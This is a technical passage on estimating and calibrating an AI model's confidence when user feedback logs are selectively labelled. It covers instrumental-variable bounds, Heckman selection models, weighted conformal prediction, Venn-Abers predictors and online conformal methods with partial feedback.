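|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious users | 210 | 40 | 50% | 84% | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Ready users | 270 | 120 | 78% | 69% | 0.54 to 0.76 |

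Random assignment makes the true accuracy the same in both groups, so it must lie within both intervals. They overlap from 0.54 to 0.76, compared with a range of 0.48 to 0.84 for the pooled log.

The table also contains evidence of private knowledge. If labels were missing at random, the checked answers would be about equally accurate in both groups, but the figures are 84% and 69%. *Missing at Random or Not* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2020) develops a formal test based on this kind of variation. The test is compatible with the theorem by Molenberghs and colleagues because it adds an assumption from outside the log, which here is that a user's readiness is unrelated to whether the answers are right.

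Chen, Li and Mao work out what such differences can establish in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. They treat the identity of the decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts the decision without otherwise being connected to the outcome. It must meet three conditions:

- Decision-makers differ in how often they reveal a label, even for cases with the same recorded features.
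- Given those features, the assignment of cases is unrelated to the true outcome and to any hidden factors.
- The decision-maker affects the recorded label only by determining whether anyone observes it.

Under these conditions, the best bounds are the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound of any decision-maker, as in the example. An exact answer requires more. With two groups, the formula is

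accuracy = difference in the share checked and right / difference in the share checked

In the example, the formula gives (0.54 − 0.42) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.43, which is far below the true 0.60 and outside the bounds. Ready users check 60 more right answers and 80 more wrong ones than cautious users do, and the formula treats these extra answers as typical of all 1,000. It would work if ready users checked an extra 20% of the right answers and an extra 20% of the wrong ones. The additional condition is that hidden factors that make an answer more likely to be right must not also change how much the decision depends on who makes it. Chen, Li and Mao consider this condition too strong for many real cases.

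They tested both versions on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They randomly assigned each loan to one of ten simulated officers, whose decisions depended partly on a hidden variable related to repayment, and then concealed the outcomes of rejected loans. Reweighting predicted repayment about as accurately as training on the accepted loans alone. The method based on bounds did better, and its advantage grew with the influence of the hidden variable. It also beat the exact method when the additional condition held, perhaps because the exact formula divides by an estimate that can be close to zero.

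These tests measured how often the model predicted the right class, which depends only on whether a probability is above or below one half. Recalibration depends on the probability itself, so the results are only indirect evidence for it. A simulation in *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) also supports using bounds when hidden factors are strong. Methods that ignored those factors deteriorated quickly, whereas bounds based on an instrumental variable stayed valid but widened.

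The second condition would probably fail in an ordinary AI product, because users choose their own questions. Experienced programmers may ask harder questions and be slower to accept an answer. The third fails if some users correct a fix before testing it, or if some teams log a success after a quick run and others only after a full test suite. Bounds from different users may then contradict each other, which would reveal the problem, but they can also be consistent and still wrong.

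A customer-support centre where software drafts the replies comes closer to meeting the conditions if each ticket goes to whichever employee is free. Some employees would be more willing than others to use the drafts. The operator would still have to make sure that tickets weren't assigned according to employees' skills.

### Heckman-type selection models

Economists have a related method, named after James Heckman, that gives a single estimate instead of bounds. It models the decision to check and the correctness of the answer together. For a recalibrator, the two equations could be:

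a user checks the answer if *a*₀ + *a*₁*z* + *a*₂*N* + *u* > 0

the answer is right if *b*₀ + *b*₁*z* + *e* > 0

*z* is the log-odds of the raw confidence. *N* is the selection variable, which affects whether users check an answer but not whether the answer is correct. For example, the software might show a random half of users a reminder to run the tests. The terms *u* and *e* cover everything the log leaves out. They are jointly normal in the standard version, and a positive correlation between them means that users tend to check answers that are more likely to be right than you would expect from the log. The second equation resembles Platt scaling but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

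Heckman's original two-step method corrects a linear regression. Mai, Du and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* that the method doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no outcomes. Analysts instead fit the equation for whether an answer is checked together with the equation for whether it is correct, choosing the parameter values that make the observed checks and verdicts most likely.

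The running example shows why the selection variable matters. At a single confidence level, the log shows that users checked 64% of answers and that 48% of all answers were both checked and right. These two facts can't determine the model's three unknowns, which are the tendency to check, the accuracy and the correlation. Splitting the users into the cautious and ready groups gives four facts for four unknowns, because the groups differ only in their tendency to check. The fitted accuracy is then about 0.57, with a correlation of 0.77. This accuracy is much closer to the truth than 0.75, the share of checked answers that were right, but it isn't exact because the invented users don't follow a joint normal distribution.

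HIV surveys have the same difficulty, since people who suspect they are infected may refuse a test. McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018) studied a survey in rural South Africa in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*. Only 45% of women agreed to a test. The researchers used two selection variables, a food voucher that some households received and the identity of the interviewer:

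| Method | Estimated share of women with HIV |
|---|---|
| Tested women only | 27% |
| Imputation from recorded features | 28% |
| Selection models, joint normal distribution | 33% to 35% |
| Selection models, best-fitting alternative | 37% to 39% |
| Bounds without assumptions | 12% to 68% |

Imputation barely changed the estimate, as one would expect if women acted on knowledge the survey did not record. The two selection variables gave similar results, which supports the correction, although neither was assigned strictly at random. The choice of distribution changed the estimate by several points.

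In *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022) compared 19 ways of modelling the dependence between participation and infection, using data on 142,706 people in seven African countries. For Tanzanian men, reweighting put HIV prevalence at 3.8% and the best-fitting selection model put it at 7.9%. For Malawian men, reweighting gave 8.9%, the selection model 9.2% and imputation 16.5%. Palma and colleagues chose the model that best fitted the observed data, but that fit can't confirm what the model implies about people who refused the test.

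A selection variable also has to change behaviour enough to be useful. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes a survey that randomised four features, including an advance postcard and a visible cash incentive, but they had so little effect on response that the researchers didn't use them for the correction. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), random incentives and reminders did raise participation, but only 3.3% of the 131,672 people invited completed the survey. A model must then extrapolate from that 3.3% to everyone, and the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

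In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) could check such corrections because they linked a survey about work to administrative records for the whole population. They found large differences between people who took part and people who did not. Their model, which used randomised incentives, gave estimates or bounds that were narrower and closer to the truth than those from other methods.

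An AI operator could randomise a reminder in the same way, which would ensure that the answers in both groups were equally good to begin with. The reminder must still not change the answers, so one that prompted users to correct a fix before running it would spoil the comparison.

### Is an interval a usable confidence?

Some decisions can be made knowing only a range for the accuracy. If the operator knows that accuracy is between 0.60 and 0.84, a user who acts on anything above 0.5 should act, and one who requires 0.9 should not. A user with a threshold of 0.7 cannot decide from the range alone.

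Rambachan and colleagues resolve such cases by choosing the action with the better worst case. This means comparing a weighted average of the interval's two ends with a threshold, where the gains and losses from each outcome determine the weights. The result can depend on how a team scores those gains and losses, even if the difference between acting and discarding stays the same. Suppose acting on a right fix leaves a team one hour better off than discarding it, and acting on a wrong fix leaves it one hour worse off. If the team knew the accuracy, it would do better to act whenever that accuracy was above 0.5. Now suppose it knows only that the accuracy is between 0.48 and 0.84. If it scores discarding as zero, the rule uses only the lower end, and the team would discard the fix. If it scores acting on a right fix as half an hour gained and discarding one as half an hour lost, and does the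 reverse for a wrong fix, the rule uses the midpoint, 0.66, and the team would act.

The worst-case loss proposed by Valdrighi and colleagues also reduces the widest interval to one number, 0.62 in the running example. Showing users the whole interval would be more honest, but "48% to 84%" would barely help them decide about a particular answer. The intervals for neighbouring confidence levels would also often overlap, which could hide that the model ranks its answers well.

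The interval is more useful to the operator as a test of whether to recalibrate at all. A raw confidence of 0.6 lies between 0.48 and 0.84, so the log gives no compelling reason to change it. A raw confidence of 0.9 for the same 1,000 answers would be too high even if every discarded answer were right, and the operator could safely lower it to 0.84. A raw confidence of 0.75 would fall within the interval despite being 15 points too high. To detect that error, the operator would need verdicts on discarded answers, for instance from a random audit.

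## Does conformal prediction under covariate shift solve the problem?

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee for a log of a given size, which the weighted and imputed estimates described earlier lack. It gives each case a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability, and the set contains the true outcome with a chance the operator chooses, such as 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but it requires new cases to resemble the ones used for calibration, and checked answers differ systematically from answers in general. A weighted version of the method can correct for this difference, but only if labels are missing at random.

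### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with a simple version called split conformal prediction:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and keep another part, the calibration set, for later.
2. Choose a score that is high when an outcome fits the model's prediction badly, such as one minus the probability the model gave that outcome.
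3. Compute the score of the true outcome for each of the *n* calibration cases.
4. Sort these scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the error rate the operator will accept.
5. For a new case, include every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a model assigns support tickets to departments. The operator has 999 tickets whose correct departments are known and accepts an error rate of 10%, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new ticket includes every department with a probability of at least 0.15. A ticket with probabilities of 0.55 for billing, 0.30 for refunds and 0.10 for technical support gets the set {billing, refunds}.

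The method works if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The new ticket's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. A poor model makes the sets larger but doesn't reduce their coverage, which is the share of cases in which the set contains the true outcome.

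Free text is harder to handle. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Prediction* that open-ended questions have infinitely many possible answers. A feedback log may also show that an answer was wrong without showing the right one. The operator can avoid both problems by predicting only whether an answer is right. The prediction set for an answer might then be {right}, or {right, wrong}, which leaves open whether the answer is right.

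In the running example, the confidence is 0.6, so "right" has a score of 0.4 and "wrong" has a score of 0.6. Suppose the operator accepts an error rate of 30%. The log holds 480 scores of 0.4 and 160 of 0.6, and the threshold is the 449th smallest, which is 0.4. Every answer therefore gets the set {right}, which is correct for 75% of the checked answers but only 60% of all answers, below the 70% target.

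The guarantee fails because the calibration cases come from the checked answers but the new case comes from all answers. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) describes the same difficulty in college admissions, where a college learns graduation outcomes only for the applicants it admitted.

### Weighting the calibration scores

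Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to how common its features are in the new population relative to the calibration set. For a log of checked answers, Bayes' rule gives

*w*(*x*) = P(*X* = *x*) / P(*X* = *x* | *O* = 1) = P(*O* = 1) / π(*x*)

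where π(*x*) is the checking probability. The numerator P(*O* = 1) is the same for every answer and cancels in the next step, so the weight is effectively 1 / π(*x*), the inverse probability weight used earlier.

The new answer also gets a weight. Each answer's share of the total is

share of answer *i* = *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ + *w*_new)

The threshold is the lowest score at which the answers scoring at or below it have shares that add up to at least 1 − α. The new answer's score is unknown, so the method places its share at infinity, above every score in the log. If all the weights are equal, each answer has a share of 1 / (*n* + 1), and the result is ordinary split conformal prediction.

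Weighting corrects the coverage in the earlier two-topic example, where 82% of checked answers and 70% of all answers were right. With a target of 75%, the unweighted method gives every answer the set {right}, which covers only 70%. With weights of 1.25 for topic A and 5 for topic B, the right answers in the log carry just under 70% of the total weight. This is below the target, so the sets include both outcomes. Such sets are uninformative, but they don't overstate what the operator knows.

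In the running example, every answer has the same checking probability, 0.64, so the weights are equal and coverage stays at 60%.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They repeatedly split the data at random, used a linear model to predict the noise, and aimed for 90% coverage. To create the shifted test sets, they drew cases with some feature values more often.

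| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, weights estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shift, weights estimated by random forests | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more across the 5,000 splits with weighting than it did without a shift, because weighting reduced the effective sample size. Logistic regression had an advantage because the researchers created the shift with a formula it could match exactly.

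### When the set must contain everything

In the example log from the discussion of large weights, 990 answers had a checking probability of 0.9 and 10 had a probability of 0.02. The weights sum to 1,600. The operator accepts an error rate of 10%.

A new answer with a checking probability of 0.02 has a weight of 50. That is 50 / 1,650, or 3%, of the total weight, and the logged answers have the other 97%. The threshold is the score with about 93% of the log's weight below it, so the prediction set can still exclude some outcomes.

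A new answer with a checking probability of 0.002 has a weight of 500 and a share of 500 / 2,100, or 24%. The shares of all the answers in the log add up to only 76%, which is less than 90%, so the threshold is infinite and the set must contain every possible outcome. With this log, the same happens to any answer whose checking probability is below about 0.0056.

More data can help if the checking probability is low but above zero. If the log were ten times as large, with the same mix of answers, the new answer's share would fall from 24% to 3%. A larger log doesn't help if users never check a certain kind of answer, as happens with a hard discard threshold. As the checking probability approaches zero, the new answer's share approaches 100%, and at zero the weight is undefined. Tibshirani and colleagues' theorem excludes this situation because it requires every kind of case in the new population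 to be possible in the calibration data.

Limiting the estimated probabilities behind the weights can hide the problem. Tibshirani and colleagues kept theirs between 0.01 and 0.99 because random forests sometimes produced an infinite weight. If an operator similarly sets a minimum checking probability of 0.01, an answer of a kind that users never check gets a weight of 100 and a share of 6%. Its prediction set may look informative even though the log contains no answers like it.

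Large weights can also make the threshold depend on very few labels. Suppose three of the ten rare answers have the highest scores in the log. Their weights total 150, so the threshold for the new answer with a 3% share is the lowest of those three scores, whatever the other 997 scores are.

### Estimated checking probabilities

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that correct coverage requires the covariate shift assumption to hold and the weights to be exact or well approximated. An operator has to estimate the weights. *Simultaneous Conformal Prediction of Missing Outcomes with Propensity Score ε-Discretization* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2024) proves that some assumption is unavoidable. If the features are continuous, no method can both guarantee coverage of the missing outcomes for every possible distribution and keep the average size of its prediction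 sets bounded.

Errors in the estimates matter less with doubly robust methods. Paul, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data*, look for the threshold below which 90% of all scores lie, including those of unlabeled cases. They estimate the percentage of scores below a given threshold with the earlier doubly robust formula, adapted to predict scores instead of correctness. As before, the main part of the error vanishes if either the model for the scores or the model for the checking probability is correct.

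The estimated percentage can fall as the threshold rises, because a single weighted correction may be negative, so the usual conformal proof does not hold. Paul and colleagues offer two solutions. The first allows a small extra error that shrinks as the sample grows. The second finds a rough threshold on separate data and fixes the score model's predictions there, so that the estimated percentage can only rise as the threshold does. If the two models are correct, the second solution has a finite-sample guarantee.

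Their methods can also use information that arrives after the prediction, which could help an operator. A user who rephrases a question right after reading the answer has probably noticed a fault. The assistant can't know this when it displays its confidence, but the operator can use it later to correct the log. Labels can go missing in stages, for example when a user must first act on an answer and then test it. In that case, the main error vanishes if at least one of the two models is correct at each stage. Rephrasing may create an overlap problem, though, because users who rephrase a question will seldom check the first answer.

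Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning*, let the analyst supply several candidate models of the checking probability and several of the outcome. They weight the labelled cases so that quantities computed from each candidate model have the same average among the labelled cases as among all cases. In large samples, coverage is correct if at least one of the candidate models is correct.

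All these guarantees require labels to be missing at random. Paul and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where labels are not missing at random, because the data then don't identify the full distribution without further restrictions. In the running example, adding candidate models based on the same logged features wouldn't help.

Some data have a structure that makes up for the missing information. *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* (2026) studies outcomes for pairs of members in a network and allows unobserved variables to affect which outcomes are missing. It assumes that relabelling the members wouldn't change the distribution. A log in which each answer goes to one user who asked one question has no obvious equivalent to this symmetry.

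### Allowing for what users know

Conformal prediction has a counterpart to the sensitivity ranges in the previous section. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021) developed it in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* for observational studies, where hidden factors may influence both who gets a treatment and how they fare. It also applies to checked answers, with checking in place of treatment.

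The analyst assumes a limit Γ on how much hidden information changes the odds of being checked. For any answer, the odds given both the logged features and the hidden information must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds given the features alone. The answer's weight is then no longer a known number but lies between two limits:

lower limit = 1 + (1 − π) / (Γπ)

upper limit = 1 + Γ(1 − π) / π

With Γ = 1, both limits equal 1/π and the method is ordinary weighted conformal prediction. With a larger Γ, it assumes the worst case for each possible threshold: scores at or below the threshold get their lower limits as weights, while scores above it and the new answer get their upper limits. The method then picks the lowest threshold for which the scores at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight.

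In the running example, the overall odds of being checked are 0.64 to 0.36, or 1.78. The odds are 4 for right answers, which is 2.25 times as high, and 0.67 for wrong ones, which is lower by a factor of 2.67. Γ must therefore be at least 2.67, although the checking ratio is only 2. The limits on the weights are then 1.21 and 2.5, which include the true weights of 1.25 for right answers and 2.5 for wrong ones. In the worst case, the right answers hold

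480 × 1.21 / (480 × 1.21 + 160 × 2.5 + 2.5) = 0.59

This is just below the true accuracy of 0.60. With a target of 70%, the set becomes {right, wrong}, so the method no longer predicts only "right" for answers that are wrong 40% of the time.

The operator can also look for the smallest Γ that changes the conclusion, which is about 1.4 here. Jin and colleagues call this the Γ-value and computed it for students who might have benefited from a programme about attitudes to learning. At 90% confidence, 7.2% of the students had a Γ-value above 2, so hidden factors would have to double or halve the odds of treatment to account for the apparent benefit. Only 20% had a value above 1.05, so for most students very weak hidden selection would be enough to account for it.

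Jin and colleagues also ran simulations in which a hidden factor determined the outcome and distorted selection nearly as badly as Γ allowed. Their intervals reached the target coverage for Γ up to 5, even with estimated selection probabilities, while intervals that ignored the hidden factor fell short.

The guarantee depends on whether Γ, the assumed limit on hidden selection, is right. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) argues that Γ is hard to interpret because the same value can mean a little hidden selection across many cases or a lot across a few.

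### What the coverage guarantee leaves open

Even if every assumption holds, conformal prediction guarantees the average coverage of sets. This differs from calibration in several ways.

Coverage can differ between groups even when the average meets the target. In the two-topic example, with a target of 65%, every answer gets the set {right}, with or without weights. That set covers 70% of answers on average, but 90% on topic A and 50% on topic B. The operator could set a separate threshold for each topic, but can't do this for every combination of features. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that a method guaranteeing coverage at every value of a continuous feature would need prediction intervals of infinite average length.

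Coverage can differ in the same way between checked and discarded answers. If users check 64% of answers, coverage could be 97% among those and 78% among the rest and still average 90%. Lee and colleagues therefore aim for coverage among the unlabelled cases. They group cases by their probability of having a label and guarantee average coverage for the unlabelled cases, given which group each case belongs to. Grouping by broad ranges of other features would be riskier, because labels that are missing at random given the exact features may not be missing at random within a broad range.

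How often a set contains the right answer also depends on its size. Suppose the support-ticket model assigns 600 of 1,000 tickets to a single department and gives each of the other 400 a set of several departments. If 500 of the single-department predictions are correct and all 400 larger sets contain the right department, coverage is 90%. But only 83% of the single-department predictions are correct, so an operator who displayed "90%" beside them would overstate their accuracy.

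### Venn-Abers predictors

One related method does produce probabilities. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, built it on isotonic regression. For each new answer, the operator:

1. adds the answer to the calibration set as if it were wrong, fits isotonic regression, and reads off its corrected confidence, *p*₀;
2. adds it as if it were right, fits again, and reads off *p*₁;
3. reports both numbers.

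If seven of the ten checked answers in a group are right, *p*₀ is 7/11 = 0.64 and *p*₁ is 8/11 = 0.73. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives a common formula for merging the two into one probability, *p*₁ / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₁). Here the result is 0.67.

Van der Laan and Alaa (2025) prove in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* that, if the calibration and new cases are exchangeable, one of the two numbers is perfectly calibrated on average over calibration sets and new cases. The operator doesn't know which number that is, because it is the one computed with the new answer's true label. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* also states that the interval between the two numbers is guaranteed to contain the true probability, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

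The gap between the two numbers reflects how much data the operator has. When van der Laan and Alaa tested a related method on outcomes rescaled to a 0–1 range, the average gap was 0.009 on a dataset with 4,354 cases and 18 features, and 0.67 on one with 797 cases and 101 features.

The gap between *p*₀ and *p*₁ doesn't reflect selection. In the running example, *p*₀ is 480/641 = 0.749 and *p*₁ is 481/641 = 0.750, so the interval is narrow but 15 points too high. A user would reasonably take that narrowness as a sign of precision, so on this log the pair could mislead more than the single figure of 0.75.

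Venn multicalibration, the method van der Laan and Alaa tested, can correct for selection that depends on logged features. The operator lists functions of the features, and the method produces a set of predictions that includes one whose errors average to zero when weighted by any function on the list. If labels are missing at random and the list includes 1 / π(*x*), this prediction has the correct average over all answers, but it isn't guaranteed to be correct at each level of confidence.

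### Selecting answers to trust

An operator may not need a probability for each answer to find a group of answers that the system can use without review. *Model-agnostic Selective Labeling with Provable Statistical Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) proposes Conformal Labeling for this purpose, which limits the expected share of wrong answers among those it accepts.

The method compares each new answer with the wrong answers in the calibration set. Suppose 250 of 1,000 calibration answers are wrong, and the model was more confident in only four of these than in the new answer. The new answer's p-value, which measures how unusual its confidence would be for a wrong answer, is then about 4.5 / 251, or 0.02. (The half is the average of a random tie-breaking term.)

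The method then chooses the most lenient p-value cut-off at which the estimated share of accepted answers that are wrong stays within the operator's limit. Suppose there are 2,000 new answers and a quarter of them are wrong, as in the calibration set. A cut-off of 0.1 would let through about 50 of the roughly 500 wrong answers. If 800 answers pass in all, the estimated error share is 50 / 800, or about 6%.

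On a set of logic puzzles, with an error limit of 10%, Huang and colleagues' method accepted 63.7% of a small language model's answers, and 9.85% of those accepted were wrong. They also found that confidence computed from the model's output probabilities worked better than confidence the model generated as text.

Using a log of checked answers in this calculation can leave the p-values valid but bias the estimated share of wrong answers. Suppose that, over a range of confidence levels, 60% of all answers are right, and at every level users check 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The p-values remain valid because the checked wrong answers have the same distribution of confidence as all wrong answers. But the operator estimates from the log that 25% of answers are wrong, when 40% are. Because the actual share is 1.6 times the estimate, a 10% limit on errors yields an error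 rate of 16%.

The older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Huang and colleagues modified, sets the cut-off as if all the new answers were wrong, rather than estimating the share that are. In this example it would keep the error share to about 4% but accept fewer answers. So the older version still limits errors under this kind of selection, even though users know things the log doesn't record.

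The method works as intended only if the wrong answers that get checked have confidence typical of all wrong answers. If users mostly discard wrong answers with low confidence, those left in the log are unusually confident, so the p-values are too high and the method accepts too few answers. If users mostly notice and discard confident wrong answers, the p-values are too low, the method accepts too many answers, and the share of errors among them can exceed the limit.

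When checking depends only on logged features, the operator can weight the p-values. Jin and Candès show that weighted p-values can lack a dependence property that the usual proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs. They therefore developed weighted conformalized selection, which computes a separate set of auxiliary p-values for each new case. It keeps the expected error share within the limit in finite samples if the covariate shift assumption holds and the weights are correct.

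Huang and colleagues didn't need any of these corrections in their experiments. They recommend drawing the calibration set at random from the unlabelled cases and having people label it, so that it resembles the remaining cases by design.

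## Can conformal methods learn online when some mistakes go unseen?

The conformal methods in the previous section set a threshold once, from a fixed log. While an assistant is in use, new verdicts keep arriving, and an operator can use each one to adjust the threshold for the next answer. Some online methods that do this have guarantees that hold for any sequence of cases, so they don't need to assume exchangeable data or covariate shift. But they require the operator to find out when a prediction set missed the truth, and the operator has no record of this for discarded answers.

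### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. Split conformal prediction uses a fixed error rate α to decide how large its sets should be. Adaptive conformal inference replaces α with a working value αₜ, which changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise. The step size γ was 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of 10% misses, each miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and each hit raises it by 0.0005, which makes them slightly smaller. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

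The working value can't run away. Below 0, the set contains every possible outcome and cannot miss, so the value rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the value falls. It follows that after *T* cases

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T*γ)

If the working value starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/*T*, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases. The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from.

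Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. They picked out four for which a fixed α clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method kept coverage near 90% for all 12.

### If only successes reach the log

Suppose the log records every hit but no misses. Then errₜ is 0 in every update, so the working value keeps rising and the sets keep shrinking. If a working value of αₜ gives coverage of 1 − αₜ, coverage halves about every 1,390 cases, falling from 90% to 45% after the first 1,390 and to less than 1% after 10,000. Coverage would fall faster if the operator counted every unrecorded case as a hit, because the working value would then rise after every case, and the sets would be empty after 1,800.

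The damage is smaller if users report some of the misses. When the operator treats silence as success and users report a share *h* of the misses, the method's true miss rate settles at α / *h*. For a target of 10%, that is 20% if users report half the misses, and 33% if they report 30%, as in the earlier complaints example.

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analyse false feedback in general. Part of their bound on the error grows with the difference between the number of hits reported as misses and the number of misses reported as hits. In a test on images, they flipped each report with the same probability. Hits were much more common than misses, so more hits were reported as misses than the reverse, and the prediction sets became too large. Unreported misses have the opposite effect, making the sets too small.

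One of their remedies is to overrule feedback that cannot be true, such as a reported miss when the set contained everything. Likewise, an empty set must be a miss, even if nobody reports it. This wouldn't help the operator who counts a lack of feedback as success. The working value would hover around 1, the set would be empty about one time in ten, and the recorded miss rate would be the desired 10% even though nearly every set missed.

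### Full, semi-bandit and bandit feedback

Online methods differ in how much information they need about each outcome. Suppose an assistant responds to each question with a list of documents, and exactly one document in the collection contains the answer.

| Feedback | Right document is on the list | Right document is not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Full | User identifies it | User identifies it anyway |
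| Semi-bandit | User identifies it | User reports a miss |
| Bandit | User reports a hit, without saying which document | User reports a miss |
| Successes only | User identifies it | Nothing |

The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, because a gambler learns what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. A log of checked answers falls between the second and last rows, because it records some wrong answers but not the discarded ones.

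A version of the adaptive update needs only bandit feedback. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ride-sharing platform that decides which drivers to notify about a trip. The platform learns whether a driver accepted, but not which other drivers would have accepted. The paper's algorithm uses the adaptive update to adjust a penalty for failure. The platform notifies every driver when the penalty passes an upper limit, and none when it drops to zero.

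Simply capping the penalty at those limits would break the guarantee, because the algorithm would discard errors it had not yet offset. The guaranteed successes and failures make the success rate approach its target for any sequence of requests. But the platform can always tell when a trip has found no driver, so it never has to infer an outcome from missing feedback.

### A threshold that only rises

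*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) presents a method for the second row of the table. Each document has a match score, and the system lists every document that scores above a threshold. The ideal threshold is the highest one at which the list still contains the right document 90% of the time. Finding it requires the distribution of the right documents' scores, but the operator never sees the scores of right documents that the list missed.

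The method works as follows:

1. Start with a threshold so low that the list contains every document.
2. After each query, record the right document's score if the user found it. If the user reports a miss, record the current threshold instead.
3. For each possible threshold, compute the share of recorded scores at or below it. Add a safety margin of √(log *T* / *t*), where *t* is the number of queries so far and *T* the number planned.
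4. Move to the highest threshold at which this total is at most 10%, but never to one below the current threshold.

The recorded scores follow a truncated version of the true distribution, in which every miss is recorded at the current threshold instead of at its true score below it. This doesn't affect estimates for higher thresholds, which would have missed the same documents. Suppose that after 10,000 queries the threshold is 0.3, users have reported 400 misses, and 200 of the documents they found scored between 0.3 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.4 would have missed 600 documents, or 6%. An operator who discarded the 400 misses would calculate 200 / 9,600, or about 2%, and raise the threshold too far. More documents would then be missed and discarded, making the next estimate even worse.

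The method never lowers the threshold, because the records below it are unreliable. This is safe as long as the threshold stays at or below the ideal one, which the margin makes very likely. Ge and colleagues prove that this holds throughout the run with a probability of at least 1 − 2/*T*, or 99.98% for *T* = 10,000 queries. They also bound the regret, the total extra loss compared with using the ideal threshold from the start. The bound grows roughly in proportion to √(*T* log *T*), so the average regret per query shrinks towards zero. Both results require the queries to be independent draws from one fixed distribution.

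The margin makes the system list extra documents. With 10,000 queries planned, the margin alone exceeds 10% for about the first 920, so the system lists every document for those queries. At the end the margin is still 3 points, so the system accepts an estimated miss rate of only 7%.

#### Three experiments

The researchers compared four methods on three tasks, each with 10,000 steps, a coverage target of 90% and five runs. In the first task, the system had to choose possible labels for an image from 1,000 classes. In the second, it searched for the right passage among 51 candidates. In the third, a seller looked for the highest reserve price at which an item would still sell 90% of the time, but saw only bids above the reserve price.

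| Method | Treatment of a miss | Coverage in all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Estimates the distribution without a safety margin | Below 90% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Lowers αₜ, but estimates quantiles only from observed scores | Below 90% |
| Direct updates of the threshold, with shrinking steps | Lowers the threshold | Reached 90%, but slowly |
| Ge and colleagues' method | Records the current threshold as the score | Reached 90% sooner |

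Adaptive conformal inference fell short even though users reported every miss. Ge and colleagues blame the quantiles, which came only from documents that users had found. The method swung between sets that were too small and too large. In theory, its long-run guarantee holds even with poor quantiles, provided the set contains everything once the working value drops below zero. But that guarantee can take a long time to become useful. With a step size of 0.001, it still allows an error of 9 percentage points after 10,000 cases.

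The new method also had the lowest regret in every task, but the researchers' loss function penalised too little coverage 100 times as heavily as too much, which favours a cautious method. The coverage results don't depend on that weighting.

### Thresholds as slot machines

A threshold that can only rise is a problem if questions get harder, because the system then needs longer lists and cannot go back to them. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution and allows each new case to depend on anything the system did before. That would cover users who change their questions in response to earlier answers.

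The algorithm treats each candidate threshold as a slot machine and keeps a running total of its estimated gains. A threshold gains most when its prediction set is small and contains the true answer. For each case, the algorithm draws a threshold at random, favouring those with high totals but giving every threshold some chance.

Semi-bandit feedback then lets the algorithm update more thresholds than the one it drew. After a hit, the operator knows the true label's score and can work out which other thresholds would also have hit. After a miss, the operator knows that every stricter threshold would have missed too, but not whether a looser one would have hit. The algorithm therefore gives looser thresholds an assumed gain at least as high as that of the stricter ones, so a reported miss pushes it towards larger sets.

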